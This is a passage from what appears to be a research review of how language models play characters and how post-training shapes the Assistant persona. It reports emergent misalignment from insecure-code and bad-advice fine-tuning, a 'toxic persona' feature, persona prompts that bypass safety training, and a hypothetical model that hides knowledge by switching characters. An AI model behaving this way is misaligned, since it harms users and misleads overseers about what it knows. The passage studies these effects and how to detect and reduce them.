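The researchers tested this by retraining only the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into move predictions and holds 8.2% of its parameters. For each of 71 concepts, they trained a separate output layer to choose the best move at every rating. In another experiment, they strengthened internal features associated with each concept and left the output layer unchanged. The table shows how often the predicted move was the best one in new positions.

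| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Concept features strengthened | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The output layer is linear, so it can only reweight what the activations already contain. Most of the information needed to find the best move must therefore have been in the activations at the lowest ratings too. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% below 1200, so the improvement didn't depend on training with low-rated examples. At all but the lowest ratings, a layer trained on one concept did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts, so the new layers hadn't simply learned to play better chess in general. Strengthening random features barely helped.

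These results favour the explanation that Maia-2 retains the knowledge but doesn't use it. They don't show where in the network a low rating has this effect, because the original output layer is the same for every rating. The researchers also selected positions in which Maia-2 could find the best move at a higher rating, and their concepts describe only the current board, so a low rating might still reduce what the network computes about the next several moves.

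A beginner who loses a queen often hasn't noticed the threat. Maia-2 predicts the beginner's move but seems to detect the threat the beginner missed. A teacher who used such a model as a simulated pupil could learn which mistakes to expect and still be misled about their cause. Nobody has shown that language models work the same way when prompted to act like a beginner. Unlike a chess rating, such a prompt also doesn't set an exact level of skill.

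### Whether a character's false beliefs register as true

Historical figures allow a similar test with language models, because these figures believed things that the models have learned are false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* had two chat models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, play 10 such figures and five typical people of various periods. For each character, the researchers compiled 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and, for comparison, 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. One of the statements Darwin would probably have believed was that a substance called the luminiferous ether carries light.

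A probe was trained on 800 ordinary true statements and 800 false ones, and its output was scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. If playing Darwin made the model represent the ether as real, the score for the statement that the ether exists should move towards 1.

The researchers also tested how firmly the models held these beliefs. They had the character state a belief, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the belief. The table shows the results for Llama after three kinds of training.

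| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a model a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it further on the character's descriptions of itself. After this training, Llama was also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, in this case giving harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. The last row is only a rough comparison, because emergent misalignment isn't a historical role and the researchers tested it with other falsehoods, such as denials of atrocities.

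The 300 answers made Llama identify itself as the character 98% of the time but hardly changed what the probe measured. With a prompt describing the character, Llama did so 100% of the time, and its representation of truth again changed little. Under every method, the character's beliefs looked somewhat truer than matched falsehoods the character would have rejected, so the role did affect the network, but not enough to make the beliefs look like facts.

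After training on the 300 answers, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43, and statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. The training had added only 0.05 to the falsehoods' score, so they must have scored well above 0 before it. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

When challenged, models trained on the 300 answers defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, but only 14% of the false ones. They often withdrew a false claim while still speaking in character. The real Darwin would hardly have given up his belief in the ether because someone mentioned unnamed experts, so the models failed to predict him. The model's knowledge of modern physics seems to have affected what its Darwin said. Chat models' tendency to give way when users challenge them wouldn't by itself explain why they gave way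 so much more often on the false statements.

Another experiment seems to show that a role can reverse a model's representation of truth without training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a pre-written conversation in which it appears to praise the spiritual power of chakras and eventually call itself a god, then asked it yes/no questions. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, and a probe for factual answers ranked the false answers above the true ones. On general science questions, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, and the probe's results changed little.

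When Gemma read a script in which two AIs argued over whether they were conscious, the probe's results flipped each time the speaker changed. They changed much less after a science fiction story that the user had asked for. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and hadn't changed its beliefs.

Their probe may have detected what the current speaker would call true. They had tried to exclude a simple version of this by including examples in which the model gives wrong answers because it is "opposite day", but a sincere believer in chakras is a different case. In the study of historical figures, a second probe separated falsehoods the character would have believed from falsehoods the character would have rejected. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. Unrelated directions in such a large space usually are, but the result still shows that the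 model has information about the character's opinions that the truth probe doesn't measure.

In ordinary role-play, the model probably represents the claim that the ether exists as something Darwin would assert and, separately, as false. Post-training had rewarded all these models for accurate answers, which may have strengthened their representation of what is true, so a base model could give a different result.

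### Writing like a particular author

Maia-2 and the historical characters had more knowledge than the people they imitated, but a model imitating a novelist may have too little knowledge of the novelist's style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared chat models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. The models and the writers each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. Both were given the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what the passage should cover.

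The prompted models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, leaving out the passage the contestants had to recreate. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
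|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |
| Better written, trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, general readers | 57% | 70% |

The shares for prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios, which can make preferences seem stronger. For trained writers judging style, the odds ratio was 0.16 with prompting and 8.16 after fine-tuning. The second figure corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time, not to a preference of eight to one, because it divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins.

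Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) apparently used the same expert judgments in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, but took the majority vote on each pair. The majority found the human passage closer to the author's style 72% of the time against prompted models, but found the AI passage closer 81% of the time after fine-tuning. The experts' opinions are probably the better guide to style, because general readers hardly agreed with one another. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was known for long sentences.

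Even for the fine-tuned models, a win means only that readers thought the passage was closer to Robinson than a trained writer's attempt was, which is a lower standard than passing for Robinson. The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is a little uneven, because three models were prompted but only GPT-4o was fine-tuned. The fine-tuned results come from only 30 AI passages, one for each author.

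According to the mixture formula, 20 excerpts should be more than enough to identify the author, so the prompted models probably had trouble continuing the text after identifying the author. They might not have learned the author's style in enough detail, and the complete works then supplied what was missing. Or they might have learned the style in pre-training, but post-training had given them habits that interfered with imitating it.

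Some evidence supports the second explanation. A detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés explained part of the trained writers' dislike of the prompted passages but not of the fine-tuned ones. The improvement also didn't depend on how much the author had written, although more books should help if the model is learning the style from them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on one novelist's books can make a model reproduce memorized text by other authors, so some of the gain in style may also be recall from pre-training. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune a model on Rushdie and then ask it to write like Robinson. If it improved nearly as much as a model trained on Robinson, most of the gain must have come from removing the assistant's habits.

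Famous authors are an easy case, because the training text probably includes their books and articles about them. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six chat models to imitate some 400 ordinary people, given five samples of each person's writing and a summary of what to say. The researchers scored the results with classifiers that recognise authors. The models came fairly close in news articles and emails but did worse in blogs and forum posts, where they often fell back on a generic tone. More samples helped only a little. Because a model can't have learned much about most of these people by name, the study tests more directly whether it can imitate a writing style from samples alone.

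None of these contests included a base model, so they can't show how well pre-training alone teaches a model to imitate. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included one in *Narrative Flattening*, where they gave several versions of OLMo 32B the first 40% to 90% of stories from *The New Yorker* and had them continue. The base model's continuations scored 0.25 on a measure of overall stylistic distance from the human originals, and the fully post-trained model's scored 0.52. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base model, a version of Llama 3.1, came closest to human writing overall.

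But a model can be close to a whole collection without being faithful to each author in it. The OLMo base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did, so its continuations covered the human range partly by spreading far beyond it. About 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20% in the originals, even though it had been given a large part of each story. Perhaps it had learned the style of emotional fiction on the web better than it had inferred each author's restraint.

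These results therefore don't settle whether pre-training alone produces faithful imitation. The prompted models that failed had been trained as assistants, and the fine-tuned models that succeeded had extra training on the author's books. Researchers could test this by having a base model continue an unpublished passage by a known author and asking the same trained writers to compare the result with the real continuation.

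### Predicting a person and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone writes can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factorise each product to predict the primes that follow.

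Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. People make them without trying, but predicting them requires knowing which mistake a particular person will make. He imagines an actress who plays you and gets your errors right without having to be as error-prone as you are. He concludes that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do.

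In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a critic objected that the comparison makes no sense without a standard of performance. The critic argued that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering a narrower claim, that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

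His argument counts against that claim. Log loss rewards better predictions even when they require abilities that no writer had, but this doesn't ensure that training produces those abilities. A model that can't factorise a large number can spread its probability over many possible digits and incur a higher loss. It can treat human error in the same way, giving a common blunder a probability of 30% because players of a given strength make it 30% of the time, without predicting which of them will make it on a given day.

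Maia-2 resembles the actress, but its results don't show that predicting beginners requires concepts that beginners lack, because it also had to predict players rated above 2000 and needed those concepts for them. A better test would train a model only on beginners' games and check whether it internally represents the threats that beginners miss. The same problem affects the historical characters, because a language model would have learned modern physics from modern texts even if it never had to predict Darwin.

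Extra knowledge doesn't always improve a performance. An actress who understood Darwin well would have him say the ether exists, even if she knew it didn't. The prompted assistants failed to imitate Robinson's style, which is an easier task than Yudkowsky's. Many different passages could sound like Robinson, but a predictor has to give high probability to the words she actually chose.

Yudkowsky expected models to produce human text through a different process from the one people use. That view has more support, since Maia-2 predicts a beginner's chess blunder without making the oversight that caused it.

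## What post-training changes in role-play

Most people who ask a language model to play a pirate are talking to a model post-trained as an assistant. Both pre-training and post-training shape how it plays the pirate, and readers can't tell from the reply what each contributed. For instance, the prompted assistants that imitated Marilynne Robinson badly may have lost an ability that their base models had.

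The assistant was itself a role at first. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues got a base model to act as an assistant without further training. They prompted it with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, according to Marks and colleagues, and the model continued the next conversation in the same way. In terms of the mixture formula, the samples made a helpful assistant the most likely speaker.

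A long prompt takes up room in the context window and costs computation on every reply. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to behave as though the prompt were there, a method they called context distillation. The penalty was

loss = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. D is the same divergence as before, so the loss reaches zero when the new model without the prompt predicts exactly what the old one predicted with it. This simple kind of post-training only moves a character from the prompt into the parameters. Contractors who talked to the models noticed a slight drop in quality after distillation.

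### Training a model on its own role-play

*Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to improve role-play. The researchers collected profiles of 3,902 characters from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each one, a chat model wrote some questions the character could answer and some the character couldn't, then answered them in character with the profile in view. The researchers then replaced the profile with a brief introduction and trained the same model to give the same answers. They called this Ditto, because the model learned from its own output rather than a stronger model's.

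GPT-4 Turbo judged the model's role-play of 100 characters that were not in the training data. It had to identify which of four characters the model was playing, rate the accuracy of the model's knowledge from 1 to 10, and decide whether the model declined questions its character shouldn't be able to answer. Harry Potter, for example, shouldn't know how to write a sorting program in Python. The table shows the scores before and after training.

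| Parameters | Character identified | Knowledge | Right questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 60% → 78% | 3.1 → 3.8 | 65% → 73% |
| 7 billion | 52% → 82% | 3.9 → 5.0 | 70% → 76% |
| 14 billion | 52% → 90% | 4.2 → 6.0 | 68% → 80% |
| 72 billion | 54% → 90% | 4.9 → 6.6 | 67% → 82% |

The models showed more knowledge of the test characters after training, even though the training dialogues were about other characters, so they must already have had knowledge they weren't using. Lu and colleagues also trained each model on dialogues written by the others. Every model stayed in character better than the dialogues it was trained on, even when a smaller model had written them. Knowledge depended much more on which model was being trained. The largest model, when trained on the smallest model's dialogues, showed about as much knowledge as the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its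 own dialogues.

A few thousand examples can teach a model to stay in character, but its information about the character comes mostly from earlier training. The experiment doesn't show how well a base model would role-play, because Lu and colleagues started from chat models whose developers had left role-play out of post-training. Those models may have scored around 50% because they had learned to act as an assistant in every conversation. If so, Ditto partly undid an effect of post-training.

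### Post-training as evidence about one character

Marks and colleagues generalise this idea into the persona selection model. During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. They say the idea is not original to them and that they aim to state it clearly and collect the evidence.

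The model makes predictions about training. Suppose developers train on a user's message x and a reply y. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and predict that the Assistant will become more like that character. As a formula, the probability of each possible character c changes like this:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

This is Bayes' rule again, with a training example as the evidence. Suppose the Assistant could be a careful programmer, a careless one or a saboteur, and that they leave a security hole in 1%, 30% and 90% of their replies. With those invented numbers, and an invented prior in the first row, a run of insecure replies has this effect:

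| Insecure replies so far | Careful | Careless | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | Under 1% | 25% | 75% |

Training on insecure code can make a model evil and not just sloppy, even though careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones. Careless programmers write some safe code by accident, so an unbroken run of security holes eventually points to a malicious one, as the table shows. But if the training had only made models sloppy, the persona selection model could have explained that too, with slightly different numbers, so predictions made in advance would be more convincing than explanations after the fact.

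Some of the evidence is anecdotal. Claude refers to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded a model for claiming to wear a blazer, so the detail probably came from pre-training. It could have come from a human character or just from how businesspeople write to customers.

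### How bad code makes a bad character

The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. When they trained chat models to write insecure code, the models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model, and that training on secure code didn't produce it.

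Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an insecure answer, then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with the answers in each set either correct or incorrect. Every set of incorrect answers made the model more misaligned than the insecure code did, while the correct answers didn't make it misaligned. After training on incorrect answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

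*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a simpler explanation, that the extra training wears away the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It began with a misalignment score of 7%, from a few narrow problems. Training on bad advice then made it about as broadly misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version. If a model with so little safety training is affected just as much, losing that training can't be the whole explanation. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on a character's replies keep their general abilities, which also counts against a general breakdown.

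Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. A grader gave higher scores to incorrect answers, and the model learned from those scores alone, with no sample replies to copy. It still became misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy". This is good evidence that the misalignment didn't come from copying the tone of training examples.

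If fine-tuning followed Bayes' rule exactly, the careful programmer in the table would have essentially no probability left after 6,000 insecure replies, yet the fine-tuned models still gave harmless answers to many questions. The results with mixed data are closer to what Bayes' rule predicts. Under the table's invented numbers, the careless programmer is most probable if half the replies are secure, and the saboteur is most probable if three quarters are insecure. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure, but with health advice, 25% bad data was enough. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only updating on evidence.

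### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

The strongest of the ten features responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in web text, so the researchers called it the toxic persona feature. It also responded to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including one for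 long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues chose these features because they affected misalignment, so the steering results partly reflect that choice. The link to villains' quotes is more informative because they didn't choose the features for what they respond to in ordinary text. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a feature the model already used for certain characters, though it may represent toxic language more than a kind of person. The same doubt applies to persona vectors for evil. No single feature produced every kind of misalignment. The toxic feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports differences between this kind of misalignment and the behaviour of a model told to be evil.

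*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four models with public weights. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

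Wang and colleagues also found the misalignment easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the two treatments didn't reverse exactly the same changes.

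### When the user asks for bad code

If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer and a saboteur will both write it, so the reply isn't evidence of which one the Assistant is. The persona selection model therefore predicts that training on such requests won't make the language model malicious. Betley and colleagues found this when they added an educational reason for wanting the code to the requests. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the resulting models wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned ones did, so they had learned to write it without becoming malicious in general.

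This is probably the best evidence that the model draws conclusions about a character, because the replies were nearly the same and only their meaning had changed. But the same models still gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the researchers added the line "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the prompt.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a case that is harder to explain, in which GPT-4.1 was trained to write insecure code under a prompt telling it to be a malicious, evil assistant. That prompt should have given the model a reason for the bad code. The model did behave better than expected on standard tests, but some harmless prompts still led to misaligned behaviour, including one that told it to be direct and honest. If it had learned only to follow instructions, a request for honesty shouldn't have had that effect. It may have learned that certain kinds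 of opening instruction come before bad behaviour.

The result about bird names involves no malice. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Very few people use those names today, so this result is harder to explain away than the one about insecure code. But the model may have inferred only that the text is old, not that its speaker lives in the 19th century. Both inferences predict the same words here, so the result can't distinguish them.

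### The Assistant's place among other characters

If post-training selects a character from those the base model already had, the Assistant should resemble some of them internally. *The Assistant Axis* gave three chat models 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures to reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the other nine directions checked, it was much nearer the middle.

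They defined the Assistant axis as

v = h̄(Assistant) − h̄(roles)

the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the other roles. Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more willing to become someone else. Told to act as a debugger and asked its name, one model normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often made the models mystical and theatrical.

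The researchers tested in two ways whether the axis existed before post-training. First, they ran the chat version's answers through the base version of one model and found nearly the same main directions. Some of that similarity would have appeared anyway, because both versions processed the same text. In a more convincing test, they added the chat models' axis to two base models as the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters and added the fact of being an AI later. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that probes for emotion worked as well in base models as in post-trained ones.

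The other characters remain within reach. Prompts that gave the three models a harmful persona got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the same questions without the persona. The researchers reduced this by capping activations:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With v scaled to length 1, h·v measures how Assistant-like the activation h is. If h·v falls below a threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. In the two models tested, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Post-training had evidently made the harmful characters less likely without removing them.

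### Behaviour that fits no character

Assistants also make mistakes that no human character would, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare this to a novel in which a scientist says that water boils at 50°C because the novelist thinks so. The character is still a scientist, but the novelist couldn't write one properly.

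This is reasonable when the network lacks the ability in question, but it could excuse almost any failure. It fails for one of their own examples, where the network clearly had the ability. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its private reasoning that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had combined two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one knowledgeable and one that says no to simple arithmetic questions because they are usually tricks. A habit from post-training, applied in the wrong place, would explain the answer without any character. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looked for such habits and found them in all seven models it tested. Rates of unwarranted rebuttal ranged from 9% to 85%, although they come from a deliberate search for failures.

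Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. In one of their experiments, a user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then breaks off just before the result. The post-trained model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave the two about equal probability. The next word was the user's, so the Assistant's preferences had affected what another speaker said. The Assistant's traits may have spread to other speakers, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

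They also describe how a model could deceive people without playing a liar. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth, and no study of either character's honesty would reveal the problem.

Other evidence suggests that post-training changes relatively little. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat layout, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might. They also cite work in which under 1% of one post-trained model's features were new. That figure could be too low if new features are harder to interpret, and even a few new features could matter a great deal.

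### Whether the Assistant is more than a part

In a public exchange with David Chalmers, Lindsey pointed out that experiments on networks have found no clear difference between a model acting as the Assistant and a model acting as John F. Kennedy. The roles may still differ in an important way, which is how well they fit the model's situation. A model playing Kennedy can't telephone his wife or sign a cheque, and if it keeps receiving programming problems and error messages, it has plenty of evidence that it isn't Kennedy. An AI assistant would expect to receive such problems and messages, so they give a model playing that role no such evidence.

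On this view, the Assistant gradually becomes a description of the system itself. Developers can choose its name and manners, but training in which the model acts and sees the results should favour accurate beliefs about what it is and can do. Finding the same features in both roles wouldn't refute this. A man who comes to believe he is Jesus presumably still uses the same brain to recognise rooms and faces. One could test this directly by telling a model it is Kennedy, training it on a lot of programming, and checking whether it still describes itself as a president in the 1960s. The navy blue blazer example suggests such self-knowledge is patchy at best.

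G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then measured how uncertain each model was about the next token while reading the answers. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's, which a pure simulator shouldn't be. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this difference. In trained models, the topic of a reply was also largely determined before the first word was written, whereas in base models several topics were still possible.

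This needn't involve a sense of self. G. and Lindsey found that even a base model becomes more certain after a run of predictable text, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. The effect was strongest for the default Assistant, but it also appeared when all the models played pirates or scientists. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed it after training on ready-made replies, before any reinforcement learning. The effect therefore can't depend on acting and seeing the results, which is a problem for the view that such experience is what separates the Assistant from Kennedy.

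*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a related experiment in which the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B summarised news articles as 22 characters. The model was then asked, in each of those roles and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written each summary. As the Assistant, it claimed to have written 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's. As the pirate, it claimed 97% of the dragon's, but as the dragon it claimed only 30% of the pirate's.

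To explain this lopsided pattern, G. compared the model's uncertainty about a text in a given role with its uncertainty about the same text as another character. For seven of the eight most distinctive roles, the Assistant was among the three best of 23 characters to compare with. So even when Llama plays a dragon, it may judge the dragon's words partly by how they differ from the Assistant's. There would be no reason for the Assistant to be the standard if it were just one character among many. But the evidence consists of correlations in a single model, and G. could not find the mechanism behind them.
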